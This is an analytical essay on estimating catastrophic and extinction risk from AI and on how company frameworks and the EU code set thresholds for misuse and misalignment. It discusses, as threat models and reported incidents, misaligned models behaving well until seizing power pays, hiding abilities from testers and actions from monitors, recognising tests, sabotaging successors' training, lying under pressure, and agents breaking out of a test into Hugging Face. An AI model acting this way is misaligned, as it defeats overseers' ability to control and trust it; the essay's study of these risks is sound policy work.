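### What past attacks and outbreaks can supply

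Terrorism records contain few cases relevant to this estimate. One database that Righetti used lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A collaborator judged from case studies that about two science graduates might have chosen an epidemic agent if they had been able to. An estimate based on two cases would change by half if a researcher classified one differently.

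Many plots never become public. Righetti counts about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that the true number of people intending to use it exceeds ten a year. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so an average over past decades may not predict the next decade well.

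Outbreak records are much fuller, which is why Righetti grades the evidence on deaths as high. They help researchers estimate how many people a virus might kill once it spreads, but are little help in estimating how likely someone is to release one, because no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. The origin of some outbreaks is also disputed, including the 1977 influenza pandemic, which may have come from a laboratory.

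Murray and colleagues point to cases in 2025 in which AI systems gave cyberattackers meaningful help. These cases show that attackers use AI. Measuring uplift also requires knowing how many of the attacks would have failed without AI, and there is no control group of similar attackers working without it. Companies can search the chats on their own services, but they can't see how people use downloaded models.

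Data are scarcest for the largest death tolls, because very large attacks are rare even if the risk is serious. Even at Righetti's higher figure of 1.0% a year, there would be a 74% chance of going thirty years without a lone attacker causing an epidemic, so such a period would provide little evidence about which of his two figures is right.

### How much of the casualty target is measured

The laboratory trial ends with a harmless virus in a sample tube, many steps short of causing a death. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that information alone may not be enough to cause harm, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

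Parry and colleagues offer a rough way to convert trial results into the risk of mass casualties. They asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters judged that a fivefold difference in success rates would little more than double the risk. This may be partly because the question included accidental laboratory leaks, and helping novices would do little to change the number of those. The conversion is based on opinion, and nobody can check it against real outbreaks.

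None of these estimates covers the smallest events that count as catastrophes in California. Righetti's estimate covers epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people and the Forecasting Research Institute's covers those that kill at least 100,000, while Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars. An attack that kills 60 people doesn't need a contagious virus, and it would involve different skills and probably different attackers. To judge whether a model poses a "material" risk of such an attack, a regulator would need new uplift trials and a new risk model. But Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person, so the regulator would have more recorded attempts to work from than it would for epidemics.

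## Estimating the probability of extinction or takeover

Righetti could draw on only thirteen recorded cases of people pursuing biological agents. There are no cases of human extinction, and no AI system has yet taken over even a small country, so estimates of the probability of either come from surveys, a forecasting tournament and chains of argument.

### What a safe record can show

Each year without a disaster is some evidence of safety, and statisticians can work out how much. If the chance of extinction is *p* every year, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the solution of

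(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large *n* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. To confirm that the risk is below Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million per year, a regulator would need 300 million safe years. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT rule out only a yearly risk above 53% (by the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation for so few years).

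Confirming an ordinary casualty limit takes a much shorter record. HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths is one in 5,000 per year. Confirming it would take 15,000 plant-years without such an accident, which 1,500 similar plants would accumulate in a decade. Pooling AI models in the same way hardly helps, because even 500 models would take 600,000 years to accumulate 300 million model-years.

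The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but developers release more capable models every few months. A misaligned system could also produce a safe record. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that such a system might behave well long after its release because openly trying to gain power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

Even a very long record can be misleading because of observation selection, which means that people can only examine a record in which they survived. If one law of nature set a high risk of extinction for many inhabited planets, nearly all of them would be destroyed, but historians on the few that remained would find no past extinction, just as they would if the risk were low.

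Physicists assessing the Brookhaven collider reasoned that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. They overlooked the fact that observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed the gap. They corrected for it with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Bostrom later argued with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg that historical records understate the rate of any disaster severe enough to have prevented observers from existing. This weakens the argument that humanity's 200,000 years of survival show the natural risk to be low, though philosophers disagree about how much. It makes little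 difference for AI so far, because four years of survival would be almost no evidence of low risk anyway.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 round, which AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

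The median doubled, but the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

The survey question is hard to use in drafting a rule because it covers misuse as well as misalignment and has no time limit, so the answers can't be converted into a yearly risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean answer of 14.4% for a version in the 2023 survey that was limited to the next 100 years.

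AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If only 20% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%. The survey could also understate the share, because it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts says misconceptions lead people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

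Wording is a more serious problem than the response rate. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully account for it. Wording can have a far larger effect on estimates of small probabilities. In a 2022 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when participants were asked for a percentage. The median fell to one in 30 million when participants were asked for odds and given examples of very rare events.

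The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The figure is presumably that high because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models, and its result probably reflects the published surveys.

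Researchers at AI companies have given some of the highest figures, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports several of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same each year, Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year and Williams's about 33%, but the two may disagree by less than that because Williams's figure is conditional. Irving was one of twelve people interviewed for a series whose makers admit that their sample isn't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

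Surveys can produce equally doubtful figures for mass-casualty events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Dividing the loss threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per person in California's law, so much of the probability may come from financial losses.

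### The tournament gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more careful than any survey. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months and were paid for persuading one another. The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. These figures come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who think governments should ignore such estimates.

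| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times as high, at 0.02% compared with 0.0001%. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite the payments.

A regulator has little basis for choosing between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, while the experts know more about AI. The organisers later checked the short-term predictions and found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. All the estimates are also old, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out.

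For some limits, though, the choice of group doesn't matter. A 0.38% risk by 2100 averages about one in 20,000 per year, nearly 5,000 times Russell's looser limit, so both medians imply that the risk from AI exceeds that limit. The disagreement matters much more for a limit near Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split his reasoning into steps to make it easier to inspect. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain from having power. This section calls them advanced agents. He estimated the probability of each step below, assuming all the earlier steps had come true.

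| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
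| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third step a fairly low probability because he thought that training strongly against observable power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. He noted on the fifth step that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from disempowering everyone.

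The resulting estimate is about 5%. Someone drafting a goal that already rules out takeover can skip the last step, which is only a judgment of how bad a permanent loss of power would be.

Small changes to the inputs can change the product a lot. Raising the probability of every step by ten percentage points (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he added a note putting the risk above 10%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain but keeps Carlsmith's other estimates gets 9.9%.

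Carlsmith also discusses how multiplying steps can mislead. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A catastrophe could also come about without all six steps, so the product is a lower bound even if every input is right. His three-step version also gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

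The breakdown is more useful than the total because two people who estimate 1% and 30% can use it to find the step where they disagree. The table also shows which steps others could observe. The first four end with a trillion dollars of damage, which officials could measure much as they would measure damage under a casualty threshold. Evidence about the fifth step would arrive only during a takeover.

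### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify a restriction to the people it affects, and that a probability can serve as justification only if it is based on a method. They consider three methods.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases of the same kind, as car insurers do. People have tried this for extinction by AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan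 and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

One could still trust a judgement if the person making it had a good record. Their best argument against this is that a record can't show whether someone has the relevant skill. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and a second was identical except that she never answered below 1%, the second would rate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. Yet their scores would be so close that telling them apart with confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

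The estimates may be too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. A similar bias in election forecasts would show up after a few results, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way.

The law professor Tokson (2024) replied in the online publication Lawfare with *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He accepts that extinction by AI has no precedent but says its components do. AI systems already surpass people in narrow domains such as chess and Go. Some have pursued the wrong goal, including one that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete it because that was quickest. Humans, as the most capable species, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. An analyst can estimate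 a probability for each component and multiply them.

These precedents show that each component can happen, but not how likely it is. An analyst who used the share of all species that humans have wiped out would get a low probability, while one who used only the large flightless birds of islands that humans settled would get a very high one. The difficulty of choosing comparable cases therefore recurs for each component, and multiplying the estimates compounds their errors, as it does with Carlsmith's steps.

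Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents did so in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording of the question, so the claim was true for at most one wording. In the latest survey, only a slim majority did so, and only among the people who replied.

His argument that governments can act without a precise number is stronger. They already do so for pandemics and climate change, though he concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials either, and officials deciding whether to launch have to rely on rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

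Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in the other direction when they conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about which of two probabilities is larger, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, it can't be shown to be small. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but someone who thinks companies need permission to endanger the public would place the burden on the companies.

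They are right on the narrower point that a legislature should not write one of these estimates into a rule, because Tokson offers no way to tell whether the true figure is 10% or 0.1%.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

So far the estimates have been large ones from worried people. A regulator enforcing a strict limit would receive very small ones from developers, and small estimates have a problem of their own. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument. The full probability is

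P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a developer presents a careful argument that its model has a one-in-100-million chance of causing extinction this year, and the regulator thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. The regulator's estimate of the extinction risk then depends on how dangerous the model would be if the argument were flawed.

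| Chance of extinction if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 million | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 100 times |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 times |

The possibility that the safety argument is flawed adds more to the total probability of extinction than the developer's calculated risk does, unless the regulator is confident that even a model with a flawed argument has less than a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone. That much confidence would be hard to justify for a system able to take over.

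A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. One of the Brookhaven calculations had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. Experts have also been badly wrong when the stakes were obvious. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

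The same reasoning applies to the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had assessed its safety said the chance of it creating a black hole that destroyed the Earth was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he had made a mistake in his reasoning was surely far greater.

When an argument concludes that the risk is one in 100 million, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because almost any other answer is higher. For the same reason, a person who has an argument that doom is 99.9% likely should lower the figure. With a moderate estimate, errors can run in either direction, so doubt isn't a reason to raise it, and a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would hardly change a forecast of 10%.

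This makes an extinction limit much harder to verify than a casualty limit. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, and a flaw would carry a one-in-100 chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds one in 100,000 to the risk. That is a twentieth of HSE's limit for an accident with 50 deaths, but 1,000 times Russell's looser limit for extinction.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving several independent arguments. Physicists at the Geneva collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if longer-lasting ones were dangerous, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot take over, and separately that its monitoring would catch an attempt. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance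 that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of extinction in that case is one in 100, this adds one in 100 million to the total risk, which is just within Russell's looser limit. But the flaws may well not be independent, since a model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

### Uses for a rough estimate

Forecasts of extinction can help governments rank dangers, as long as the same people estimate all of them. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100. If they exaggerate every risk by the same factor, the ranking is still correct, and officials can use it to divide a research budget. The ranking is unreliable if they exaggerate the risk from AI in particular, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

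The estimates can also support a case for precaution. A measure that would be worthwhile at a 0.3% risk by 2100 is justified on the median estimate of either tournament group, and on Carlsmith's lowest inputs, which give about 1% by 2070. The case for it doesn't depend on whether the risk is 3% or 12%. Opponents of the measure would need to defend an estimate near the superforecasters' lower quartile, or show that it wouldn't work.

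A regulator could not use these estimates to certify that a company has complied with a limit, because the result would depend on whom the regulator asked. If the limit were a 0.28% probability by 2100, AI would fail on the experts' median estimate but pass on the superforecasters' lower quartile, and nobody could show afterwards which group had been right.

The estimates also cover AI in general rather than any particular model. The surveys and the tournament asked about all future AI, from every company and country, and Carlsmith's 5% covers every advanced agent that anyone builds before 2070. A developer can repeat an uplift trial after adding a safeguard to see whether the safeguard helped. But if the developer halved the chance that its newest model would cause human extinction, no one could detect the improvement in these figures.

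## How rules and company policies specify misuse and misalignment

A developer can't use forecasts for AI as a whole to decide whether to release one model. Safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice mostly use capability thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues would derive these thresholds from a risk tolerance, which the frameworks and the code usually lack.

### From a tolerance to a threshold

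For misuse, the three steps from tolerance to risk model to capability threshold take little arithmetic. Suppose again that would-be mass killers make ten attempts a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success without AI.

1. The regulator allows a model to add at most one successful attack every 200 years, or 0.005 a year.
2. If the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *r*, and a share *s* of attackers get past its safeguards, it adds 10 × 0.001 × (*r* − 1) × *s* attacks a year.
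3. With no safeguards, *s* is 1, and the added risk reaches 0.005 when *r* is 1.5.

A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it raises an attacker's chance of success by half. A developer could still release a more capable model with good enough safeguards. If *r* were 6, those safeguards would have to stop nine attackers in ten.

Stelling and colleagues, who graded twelve companies' frameworks for the research group SaferAI, want companies to publish pairs of this kind. They say that once measured risk reaches a stated level, measured safeguards must also reach a stated level, and a company that can't meet this requirement should pause. They also recommend a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so the company in the example might act at 1.25 instead of 1.5.

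Someone then has to measure *r*. The Hong trial's interval for a typical laboratory task included both no help and more than a doubling. So even with an agreed tolerance and risk model, the best trial available could not have shown whether mid-2025 models had reached this threshold.

For misalignment, the derivation fails at the second step. A risk model would have to multiply the chance that training gave a system harmful aims, the chance that it acts on them, the chance that monitoring misses this, and the chance that the damage is irreversible. Analysts have no past cases from which to estimate these numbers, so they can't solve the formula for a level of ability.

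### The EU code's procedure

Signatories to the EU's code commit to something close to all three steps. They estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, sort the risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why a model's tier is acceptable before they go ahead. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The code applies this procedure to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the code and California's law. The framework has risk tiers for each risk.

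European rules formally treat misuse and misalignment alike, but each company that signs the code of practice chooses its own risk tiers and may estimate risks qualitatively. One company could therefore call a loss-of-control risk acceptable while another calls the same risk unacceptable, and both could be following the code.

Outside researchers have tried to give companies more guidance. In 2025, Raman and co-authors recommended that developers and governments set thresholds for intolerable risk, levels at which development or release should stop. They advised comparing a model with a baseline and leaving a margin of safety for what the tests miss. This is good advice for biological weapons, where a drafter can add a margin by lowering a threshold from 1.5 to 1.25, but a drafter would need a scale for measuring misalignment before adding a margin for it.

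### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In SaferAI's December 2025 study, total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices.

Copying each other's best practices would help companies least with analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a risk tolerance. A company that adopted all the best existing practices would score only 39% in this area, compared with 75% for risk governance, such as audits and board oversight. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods of risk analysis for AI may still need developing. Every company did badly on the criterion for risk tolerance, which requires both a probability and a severity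 of harm.

They also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified. This matters more for misalignment than for weapons, because a company can copy a list of dangerous pathogens from public health agencies but has no list of the ways a model might go wrong. Many frameworks also leave open whether the company will pause development, using phrases such as "may consider". Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

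The scores are limited because the graders checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and because some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

### The thresholds compared

Anthropic last revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The tables give the date of each text. Where a framework has several levels, the first table mostly gives the level that applies soonest.

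| Framework | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly" helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | None | Has enough access and capacity for subterfuge that irreversible sabotage is plausible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | No category of its own |
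| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives uplift that adds expected harm at "severe" scale | The same, for high-impact attacks | Is aware and stealthy enough that the company can't rule out its undermining human control |
| Meta, February 2025 | Uniquely enables a catastrophic attack | The same, for example by breaking into a well-protected corporate network unaided | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted requests | The same limit | Is dishonest on half or more of a test called MASK |
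| EU code, July 2025 | Company sets its own tiers | The same | The same |

The tests and safeguards vary less between weapons and cyberattacks, so the next table groups those two as misuse.

| Framework | Test | Safeguard against misuse | Safeguard against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed test; a reasoned case in a risk report every three to six months | Filters on dangerous answers, vetted access, attack testing, security controls (biological and chemical only) | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on monitoring |
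| OpenAI | The company's evaluations and expert review | Sufficient safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level | A list of options |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning evaluations | A case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and protection against theft | Automated monitoring at the lower level; research for the higher one |
| Meta | Threat modelling and expert testing | No release, or no further development, until the risk falls | None |
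| xAI | Benchmarks | Refusals and filters | Keep the rate below the limit |
| EU code | Evaluations, usually including outside evaluators | Enough to make the risk acceptable | The same |

None of these policies uses California's threshold of 50 people as a basis for the company's decisions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for regulators. A regulator may therefore learn little from a company's best-known policy about how it handles an attack with 60 casualties.

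### Vague words about weapons

The biological thresholds are more detailed than the misalignment ones, but they are still imprecise. Analysts could disagree about whether the Hong trial's gain of about 14 percentage points at growing cells is "meaningful", because OpenAI does not specify what ratio would qualify. Anthropic likewise gives no ratio for "significantly".

A higher threshold in Anthropic's policy, for novel chemical and biological weapons, is much better specified, mostly in footnotes. The harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The model reaches the threshold if it would let this team do what would require one of a few hundred leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

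That wording specifies the severity, the attacker and the baseline, but not how often the team would have to succeed. It is therefore unclear whether the team "could" cause a pandemic with a model that gives it a 2% chance of success, or only with one that gives it a 60% chance.

xAI's limit of one answer in 20 restricted requests has no vague words, but it isn't obviously strict. Someone who rephrases a refused request 20 times would get at least one answer about 64% of the time, if each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance. The limit also counts answers, whatever their value to an attacker, so a company could meet it while answering the most dangerous 4% of requests.

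Safeguards against misuse are sometimes easier to test than the danger itself. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as everyone in its bug-bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, based on a comparison between an automated system and bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and a system that beats several hundred bounty hunters may still miss what a government's hackers would find. But Anthropic could have failed to meet the goal, and someone else could repeat the comparison.

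Anthropic's alignment plans have no such pass mark. The company promises "systematic" assessments of Claude's tendencies that "meaningfully" incorporate methods for examining a model's internal workings, but it doesn't specify what result would count as failure.

### Cyber thresholds and OpenAI's rewrite

Whether a model can break into a computer is comparatively easy to test, because the attack either works or doesn't. Applying OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, called Critical, still takes some judgement. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Testers could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened", but they could show each other which systems the model had broken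 into.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both developments as reasons for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

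Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

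The 2025 framework's Critical threshold anticipated a model like Astra, but the framework had no threshold for agents that break out of a test. Its three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It did list safeguards against a misaligned model, but a blogger complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally omitted how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, which left little to enforce.

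Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is harder to explain by measurement problems, because cyber ability is probably the easiest of the three risks to test. It is the only one of the three missing from Anthropic's policy, which otherwise goes furthest on misalignment.

### Misalignment without an acceptable level

Google DeepMind's misalignment levels concern what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At the higher level, the company can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's output, including its written reasoning.

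"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for further work but a poor measure of risk. Better tests could move a model back below the threshold without any change to the model, and careless testers could wrongly place a model below it because they failed to think of a way round the oversight. Google DeepMind stated that these levels carried no explicit risk acceptance criteria. A company whose model reaches one knows that it should add monitoring, but not how low the remaining risk must be before it can continue.

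Anthropic defines its misalignment threshold partly by how people use a model. To meet it, a model must have extensive access to sensitive assets, and people must rely on it heavily. An inspector could check much of this by listing which systems the model can change and who reviews its work. The rest of the definition, a "moderate capacity" for goal-directed action and subterfuge, is no more precise than the wording on weapons.

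Anthropic recommends that any company whose models reach this threshold make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This standard is unusually close to a version of the extinction goal that could be used in practice. It covers a model that secretly corrupts its successor's training, even if that kills nobody. But to check the argument, a reviewer would have to judge how much sabotage would change the odds of a later catastrophe, and no one can estimate those odds even without sabotage.

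Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the argument for the company's own models in words rather than numbers. It claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Of the four lines of evidence for this claim, two support the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine more than one line of evidence, and Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

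Anthropic also claims that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment existed. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. Then the chance that a model is misaligned in this way and that the safeguards would fail against it is 0.8%. To meet Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million, the chance that such a model would attempt a catastrophe and be able to cause one would have to be no more than about one in 800,000. Anthropic doesn't claim to meet Russell's limit, and because it gives no number of its own, readers can't tell which limit, if any, it does claim to meet.

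### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's 2025 framework is the exception among these texts, because it has a numerical limit for loss of control. The company will deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK is below 1 in 2. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built this test to separate lying from ignorance. The tester asks a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true, then puts it under pressure to state something else, for instance by casting it as the press officer of a company with something to hide. A model that contradicts its earlier answer has been dishonest.

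The limit meets some of the requirements for a measurable target. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test and get a similar result. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is only about three percentage points. xAI also knows not to deploy a model that fails.

Under xAI's threshold of one half, a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time passes. xAI may have had reasons for choosing one half over one third or one tenth, but no risk model connects any of these rates to a probability of losing control.

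A low rate of lying on MASK might not indicate a controllable model. A model that plays a dishonest press officer when told to is following instructions, and one that refused would score better on MASK but be less obedient. A model with harmful long-term aims could also answer every question honestly because lying in a test gains it nothing. Honesty matters for control because overseers depend on what a model tells them about its work, but a useful limit would apply to how often the model misleads them about its own actions.

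A low pass mark can also mislead legislators. A company that meets it can truthfully report that its model satisfies its loss-of-control criterion, and a legislator may not ask what the criterion was. Google DeepMind's admission that it had no acceptance criteria is more informative than such a report.

### Numbers for automated AI research

The most developed numerical thresholds in these frameworks are for AI systems that speed up AI development, rather than for weapons or misalignment in the narrow sense. Companies worry that progress could outpace their ability to test and control new models, and that models would do much of the safety work themselves.

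Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest level of self-improvement if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

Anthropic's policy sets two alternative criteria. The first is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, research automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Double the rate means two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

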